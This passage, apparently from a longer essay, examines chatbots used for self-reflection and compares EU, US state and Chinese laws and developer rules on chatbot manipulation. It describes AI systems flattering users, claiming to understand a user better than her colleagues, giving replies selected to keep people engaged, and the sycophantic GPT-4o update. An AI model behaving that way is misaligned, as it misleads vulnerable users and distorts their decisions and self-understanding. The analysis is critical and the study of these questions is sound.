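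Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking with an AI-generated future self reduced people's anxiety and negative emotions and strengthened their sense of continuity with their future selves. Users could supply memories they were proud of, turning points and the life they hoped to lead. A sense of continuity is a kind of coherence, so the conversation affected more than mood. But the story's ending came from the user's hopes, and as Camp pointed out, nobody knows the ending yet. Dana could usefully compare how a future self who heads a department and one who owns a nursery each interpreted the evening course, but if she heard from only one, she might mistake its story for a forecast.

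### Everyday reflection and philosophical questions

Most people who reflect with a chatbot use a general-purpose one. Kvietkute and Ness (2025), in *Encountering Generative AI*, interviewed 16 people in Norway, aged 20 to 25, who regularly used ChatGPT for self-reflection. One had pasted in a 5,000-word autobiography and asked whether the patterns in it made sense. Another question was "Why do I always fall for unavailable partners?"

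The users Kvietkute and Ness interviewed valued ChatGPT's answers but doubted them. One said that it revealed patterns they hadn't noticed and that even the far-fetched links were thought-provoking. Another observed that it always tries to find links, "even when they might not be there". A chatbot asked for patterns in 5,000 words about someone's life will supply some, which makes the story more coherent but not necessarily more accurate. These users sensibly treated the patterns as suggestions. But the researchers recruited people who already used ChatGPT in this way, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who tried it and gave up.

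The researchers also distinguish consulting a chatbot from letting it decide. Some interviewees asked it for arguments and then made up their own minds, while others sometimes did what it recommended because that was easier than thinking. Most fell in between, and Kvietkute and Ness worry that people could gradually go from consulting a chatbot to letting it decide without choosing to.

In *AI Companions for Philosophical Health* (2025), the philosopher de Miranda proposes a division of labour that would guard against this. The AI offers questions and ideas from philosophy, and the person decides what they mean for her life. If someone has a sense of purpose but doesn't act on it, the AI asks what makes the purpose feel disconnected from her daily choices, rather than recommending a planning technique. It might draw on Frankfurt's work on what people most deeply want. It should also admit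 what it can't know, such as what it feels like to have a body. An organisation that promotes this approach has offered a free chatbot called Philai since June 2025.

De Miranda supports the proposal with a survey of 288 people about their outlook on life, which didn't test a chatbot. Of the respondents, 47.6% ticked a statement about having a strong sense of purpose and 38.9% ticked one about their mission shaping their existence. De Miranda reads the difference as a gap between having a purpose and living by it. But respondents could tick as many statements as they liked, and leaving one blank doesn't mean they disagreed with it. The proposal's design is reasonable, but nobody has measured its effects. Its questions also contain assumptions, since asking why a purpose feels disconnected presupposes that it does.

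### People without a safe listener

The case for chatbots is most urgent for people who risk losing their home, family or safety by confiding in the wrong person. Suppose a teenager wonders whether he is gay, and his parents have said they would throw out a gay son. He can't safely talk this through with anyone he knows, but he can ask a chatbot how other people worked it out, or write a sentence about himself to see how it looks.

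None of the studies of reflection tools described here set out to follow people exploring their gender or sexuality, so they offer only indirect evidence about this group. In Yang and colleagues' study, a student from a conservative country had met judgemental mental health professionals, and said he didn't feel judged by the first-person text. Some of the Norwegian interviewees asked ChatGPT whether particular sexual practices were normal, and one liked getting answers "without feeling embarrassed". These people found it easier to talk to a machine, but their comments don't show that they understood themselves better afterwards.

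Accuracy is also harder to judge here because the teenager was hiding something from his family. If they say he has never seemed gay, that mostly reflects how well he hid it. His own experience and his approval over time have to count for more, and a chatbot would do better to help him describe what he feels than to tell him whether he is gay.

Rewriting thoughts seems particularly risky for him. A tool that looks for distorted thoughts might treat "my parents will throw me out if they know" as catastrophising and rewrite it as an opportunity for honest conversation. If his fear is accurate, he could lose his home by acting on the rewritten thought. The man with the visa problem experienced a milder form of the same mistake.

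Privacy also matters more for him. Several of the Norwegian interviewees deleted chats or withheld sensitive details because they didn't know where the information went. The teenager's parents could find his chat history on a shared computer before he has decided whether there is anything to tell them. Jeon and colleagues add that adolescents may be especially likely to absorb an AI's description of who they are. A chatbot may still be the best listener he has, but it should not try to settle the question before he does.

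### What therapists leave to the client

Therapists also influence the stories people tell about themselves, and several established methods limit how much of the story comes from the therapist. In the stone therapy that inspired InnerPond, the client picks the stones and names them. In the empty-chair exercise, the client talks to an empty chair as if another person or a part of herself were sitting in it. More generally, client and therapist build a working alliance, in which the client trusts the therapist, takes part in decisions and keeps ownership of her story. The strength of this alliance helps predict how well therapy works.

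Counsellors who use motivational interviewing listen for signs that a client is committing to a change, because how firmly she states her commitment predicts whether she will act. Her words are informative because she chose them, so if a tool writes "I am committed" for her, the sentence does not show that she has decided to change.

A therapist would also ask the client whether each harsh thought was really true, but the rewriting tool worked through that question out of sight and showed the client only the conclusion. The hidden steps may have been the most useful part for self-understanding.

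InnerPond also departs from its model, because it names the parts before the client has looked for them. Jeon and colleagues did this because finding the parts unaided is demanding, and some participants did need the help. A compromise would be to ask for two or three parts first and offer generated ones afterwards. That would at least show which parts came from the person.

Human therapists don't always follow these methods, as the student who felt judged found, and chatbots don't follow them automatically. Chiu and colleagues found that language models playing therapists behaved much like low-quality human therapists, although the clients in the study were simulated.

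### Conditions that recur

Similar conditions appear in the more encouraging results and in participants' complaints about the rest. Researchers have tested few of them directly.

| Condition | Where it comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers questions about her own life | Career trial, InnerPond | People improved in both formats of the trial, but it had no group without the questions |
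| The questions come in a conversation | Career trial | Tested at random: slightly less commitment and more doubt than with a form, but more flexibility |
| The chatbot doesn't press for a decision | Career trial | People pressed more had more doubts; the cause is uncertain |
| The person can edit, reject and add descriptions | InnerPond, rewriting study | Participants valued it; no comparison |
| New interpretations come from a separate voice, as "you" | Rewriting study | Some participants wanted it and others preferred "I"; no comparison |
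| The chatbot knows enough about the person's situation | Rewriting study | Participants complained when it didn't; no comparison |
| A copy of the user is believable | Self-copy experiment | Linked to engagement; no evidence on self-understanding |

*Reflective Agency*, an analysis of six AI journaling apps and users' responses to them, broadly supports this list. It concludes that automating too much of a person's reflection can erode her agency, and recommends leaving her room to interpret her own life.

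These conditions can conflict. A chatbot needs details about Dana's life to avoid giving empty advice, but with years of notes it can also produce an interpretation before she has reached her own. Generated suggestions help people who don't know where to start, but those people may be the least likely to reject a bad one. It would make sense for Dana to write her own account first, then answer questions about it, and only then ask for other interpretations, preferably more than one.

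Researchers could test that order cheaply by giving half the participants the interpretations first. A month later, they could ask each participant which parts of the new account she still accepts and where she thinks each part came from, then check the answers against the transcript. Asking only whether people felt better or enjoyed the conversation would not be enough.

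## Where laws and developers have drawn the line

Without waiting for better experiments, the European Union, China and several American states have regulated how chatbots may influence their users, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their own models. Few of these rules concern life stories directly, but each implies a view of when influence becomes manipulation.

### The European ban, condition by condition

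Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and the bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones. Article 5(1)(a) now applies to anyone who markets, supplies or uses an AI system if four things are true:

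1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. They don't bind the courts.

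In the European Commission's reading, "purposefully" in the first condition doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. A system can fall under the ban even if it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or because they were rewarded during reinforcement learning. This is close to Klenk's idea that a system's function can take the place of an intention. If the manipulation is merely incidental, a provider that has taken suitable precautions doesn't fall under the ban. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a companion chatbot that begs its users to stay isn't exempt just because they can see what it is doing.

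Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. The Commission makes allowance for models that produce such information by accident, especially if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the product out of sensitive areas such as health. The provider of reply B, the unfounded "free spirit" verdict, would probably rely on this allowance.

For the second and third conditions, the Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which gives people relevant and accurate information and helps them evaluate it. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but when manipulation is closely tailored, they may consider its effect on one particular person. The Commission also borrows the consumer-law principle that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. A chatbot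 that reminded Dana of the course, the choir and the promotion but never of the half-marathon could therefore be a problem even though everything it said was true.

The fourth condition excludes the most cases. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small effects accumulate. The guidelines give two AI companions as examples. The ban may apply to one that makes people emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behaviour. It doesn't cover the other, which uses human-like manners to keep people engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

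Article 5(1)(a) treats manipulation as going around a person's reasoning, but it also requires harm. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation similarly, but their definition doesn't depend on the outcome. If a provider tricked Dana into applying again, and she got the job and was happy in it, the trick would probably be lawful under Article 5(1)(a). Other European law might still apply. The ban on unfair commercial practices has no threshold of significant harm, so it might cover a misleading reply that keeps someone paying for a subscription.

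### Whether a changed self-narrative is enough

Suppose reply B has convinced Dana that she is a free spirit, but she hasn't yet acted on it. Article 5(1)(a), as worded, doesn't cover her new self-description by itself, because the technique has to lead to a decision. The European Commission says that impairment can affect how people form opinions and beliefs, and that subliminal techniques can influence their values without their knowing. But it treats these effects as ways a decision can go wrong, and doesn't list a distorted belief as a separate harm.

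Authorities can still act before any distortion or harm has happened. If there were good evidence that a product kept talking upset employees into resigning, an authority could intervene while Dana's letter was still in the drawer. Inaction may also count, since deciding not to apply next year is a decision.

The ban doesn't protect someone who comes to think worse of herself but behaves as before. She has still lost something, according to the view that self-narratives need honest partners. But there are practical reasons for leaving her out. It is much easier for a regulator to establish that someone resigned than that her life story has become less her own, and the Commission thinks bans with such large fines should be interpreted narrowly.

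Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require the exploitation to impair an informed decision, because these people may already find it harder to make one. The Commission says this part doesn't cover grievances or loneliness, which anybody may experience, although exploiting them can still fall under 5(1)(a). Dana's disappointment therefore doesn't qualify. Temporary unemployment may, so she could have more protection after resigning than while she was deciding whether to.

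### American notices and New York's list

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it isn't one. Operators must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

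The law has no rule on flattery or manipulation, though an earlier draft came closer to one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that draft included a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that duty.

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Under *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026), operators must tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. The law also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

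These notices are meant to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, so they too belong with the view about reasoning. Dana is more likely to mistake the chatbot for a neutral observer. The notices wouldn't correct that, and a reminder that it's a machine might make it seem even more neutral. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, labelling replies as AI didn't weaken their influence.

Both states have since passed stricter laws for children. California's, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. New York's is more relevant to self-narratives because it regulates what a chatbot says. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026,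 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It isn't limited to companions, and covers almost any generative AI system that talks with people in ordinary language. Among other things, a chatbot talking to someone under 18 may not:

- suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over her;
- present outputs as its own opinions, or make emotional appeals;
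- engage in "flattery or sycophancy";
- ask about the user's emotions unprompted, beyond responding directly to what she wrote;
- use personal information that she gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
- encourage her to keep their conversations secret or to isolate herself.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Much of the law's list resembles El-Sayed and colleagues' six mechanisms, and it again best fits the view about reasoning. Unlike the EU's ban, the law doesn't require evidence that a reply changed someone's mind or hurt them.

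The twelve-hour rule would stop a chatbot from using against a teenager in Dana's position last spring's remark about giving up, but it would also stop the chatbot from reminding her of last spring's half-marathon.

The law may also affect adults. An operator can offer the banned features only to adults whose age it has checked by an approved method. If it hasn't checked Dana's age, it has to treat her as a minor.

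### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's rules for human-like chatbots, in force since 15 July 2026, go further than the American laws in protecting adults. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. The summary doesn't make clear whether flattery that leaves a user's relationships intact would be an offence. Providers also may not use emotional manipulation to get users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests, or design a service to replace social contact or control people's psychology.

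Providers must also tell users that they are talking to AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must repeat this and show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. They must let users leave promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them from leaving, which rules out answering a goodbye with "one more thing". Minors may not have virtual partners or family members.

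The rules apply only to services that simulate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, so a general-purpose chatbot might not be covered, even on nights when Dana confides in it. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's health suffers, but authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

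China's rules come closest to the view that people need honest partners, because they treat damage to a user's other relationships as part of what makes a chatbot's conduct wrong. They are also the only rules discussed here that restrict chatbots from catering to an adult user's wishes.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Disclosure | Dependence | Content of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | In force | Not in this article | Banned if it results from manipulation or exploitation and significant harm is likely | Same condition |
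| California, SB 243 | In force | If people might be misled; always for known minors | Break reminders for known minors | Self-harm; sexual content for minors |
| New York, companion law | In force | At the start and every three hours | No rule | Self-harm |
| New York, S. 9051-B (minors) | From 1 January 2027 | No posing as human | No simulated relationships | Flattery, opinions, emotional appeals |
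| China | In force | Required | Providers may not induce it | Excessive catering, emotional manipulation and much else |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. A model shouldn't steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation or by emphasising some facts and hiding others. It should help users, not flatter them or always agree with them. In October 2025 OpenAI added that its models should respect people's relationships with others and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with mental distress. Like the company's commitment about time on site, these rules are closest to the view that the provider's aims are what matter, because they mainly forbid hidden purposes.

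In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, a long statement of the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution permits Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Noggle would also allow such emotional appeals, as non-rational counselling. The constitution's rule of thumb is that if Claude would be reluctant to tell someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Developers who build apps on Claude may give it a different name and personality, but may not make it use false urgency or threats against users' interests.

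The constitution adopts the endorsement view of reliance, under which depending on Claude is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Claude should give emotional support to a person who comes for it, but should also show that it cares about them having other people to turn to. This standard is sensible, though Claude has to guess what Dana would endorse after hearing only her side of the story.

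Outsiders know little about how well models follow their developers' rules. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Sharma and colleagues analysed Claude conversations from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so their findings don't show how well later models follow it.

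Dana also can't enforce these rules, and the companies can rewrite them whenever they like. General consumer law does give states some power over what the companies do. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### Dana's replies under each rule

New York's list protects minors, so in that row of the table Dana is seventeen and wanted to be shift leader at a café. In the China row, the replies come from a companion app.

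| Rule | A: asks for evidence | B: "free spirit" | C: adds that it understands her better than her colleagues do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed | Almost certainly allowed | Allowed, unless replies like it are likely to cause significant harm |
| California SB 243 and New York's companion law | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York S. 9051-B | Allowed, with limits on memory and questions about feelings | Probably banned | Banned |
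| China | Allowed | Probably allowed as a single reply | Probably banned if it is part of a pattern |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Allowed | Against the rules | Against the rules |
| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Against the rules | Against the rules |

An adult in Europe or America therefore has almost no legal protection against reply B, and usually none against C. Under the EU's ban, an authority would need to assess the whole product behind C. The commercial tuning would be evidence of a manipulative objective, and the claim to understand Dana better than people who have worked with her is misleading. But the authority would still have to show that such replies were likely to seriously harm people, for example by damaging their income or mental health.

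B breaks the developers' rules for a simpler reason, which is that the chatbot has no basis for what it says. The rules are stricter than the law in this respect, because neither company needs to prove that the reply harmed anyone before it trains its model to stop giving such replies.

Reply C would break several of the rules on New York's list. It flatters a seventeen-year-old and probably implies a personal relationship with her. Reply A complies as long as it sticks to facts. It might break the rule on emotions if it asked, unprompted, how she had felt when she left the course, although a good listener would probably ask that.

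### Whether to leave milder influence alone

One serious argument for leaving replies like B to the companies and their users is that regulating them could threaten free expression. Friends, novelists and astrologers tell people what they are like all the time, and a government that could forbid this would gain power over how citizens describe themselves. China's rules make this concern plausible, because the article that protects users from emotional manipulation also bans content that violates "socialist core values". The same regulator therefore both protects and restricts a person working out her religious or political identity with a chatbot. In the United States, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on First Amendment grounds, according to Nelson Mullins.

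Vagueness is another problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a girl writes that she has finished her first half-marathon, a chatbot could presumably reply "well done", but perhaps not "you're extraordinary". At $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might prevent its chatbot from saying anything encouraging. Even Smith and colleagues had trouble agreeing on which tactics a reply contained.

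The laws also differ in how paternalistic they are. Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded Values and Procedural Defence"), compares a draft of China's rules with the earlier laws in New York and California. On Xin's reading, the American laws let users decide how intimate to be with a machine and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships and values as well. New York has now moved some way towards the Chinese approach for minors, for whom paternalism is easier to justify than for adults.

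Rules meant to protect minors can also backfire. If a teenager wonders whether he is gay and his parents would throw him out for it, a chatbot could be right to advise him to delete the conversation from the family computer. But that advice might also count as encouraging secrecy, which New York's law forbids.

These objections are strong against bans on particular kinds of sentence, but much weaker against rules on how providers choose a chatbot's replies. Such rules could require a chatbot to let people leave, or forbid providers to select replies for keeping people typing, regardless of whether the replies are true. Neither rule would forbid anyone to call Dana a free spirit, and neither is very paternalistic, because Dana never asked for replies chosen to keep her typing and could still ask for flattery if she wanted it.

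The vagueness of "manipulative" is harder to avoid. "Misleading" is also broad, and European courts have made its meaning more precise over the years by asking how an average consumer would react. They could do the same for "manipulative", but companies would face uncertainty in the meantime. That is a reason to start with duties that an inspector can check from a company's records and training signals.

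Users mostly can't tell when a chatbot is misleading them, which weakens the case for leaving everything to them. But the evidence that a single reply like B does lasting damage is weak. For adults, that favours requiring the chatbot to say it is guessing over banning the guess. The case for regulating C's tuning is stronger, because the same selection process affects every conversation Dana has with the product. California considered roughly this kind of rule on unpredictable rewards, for users of all ages, but later removed it.
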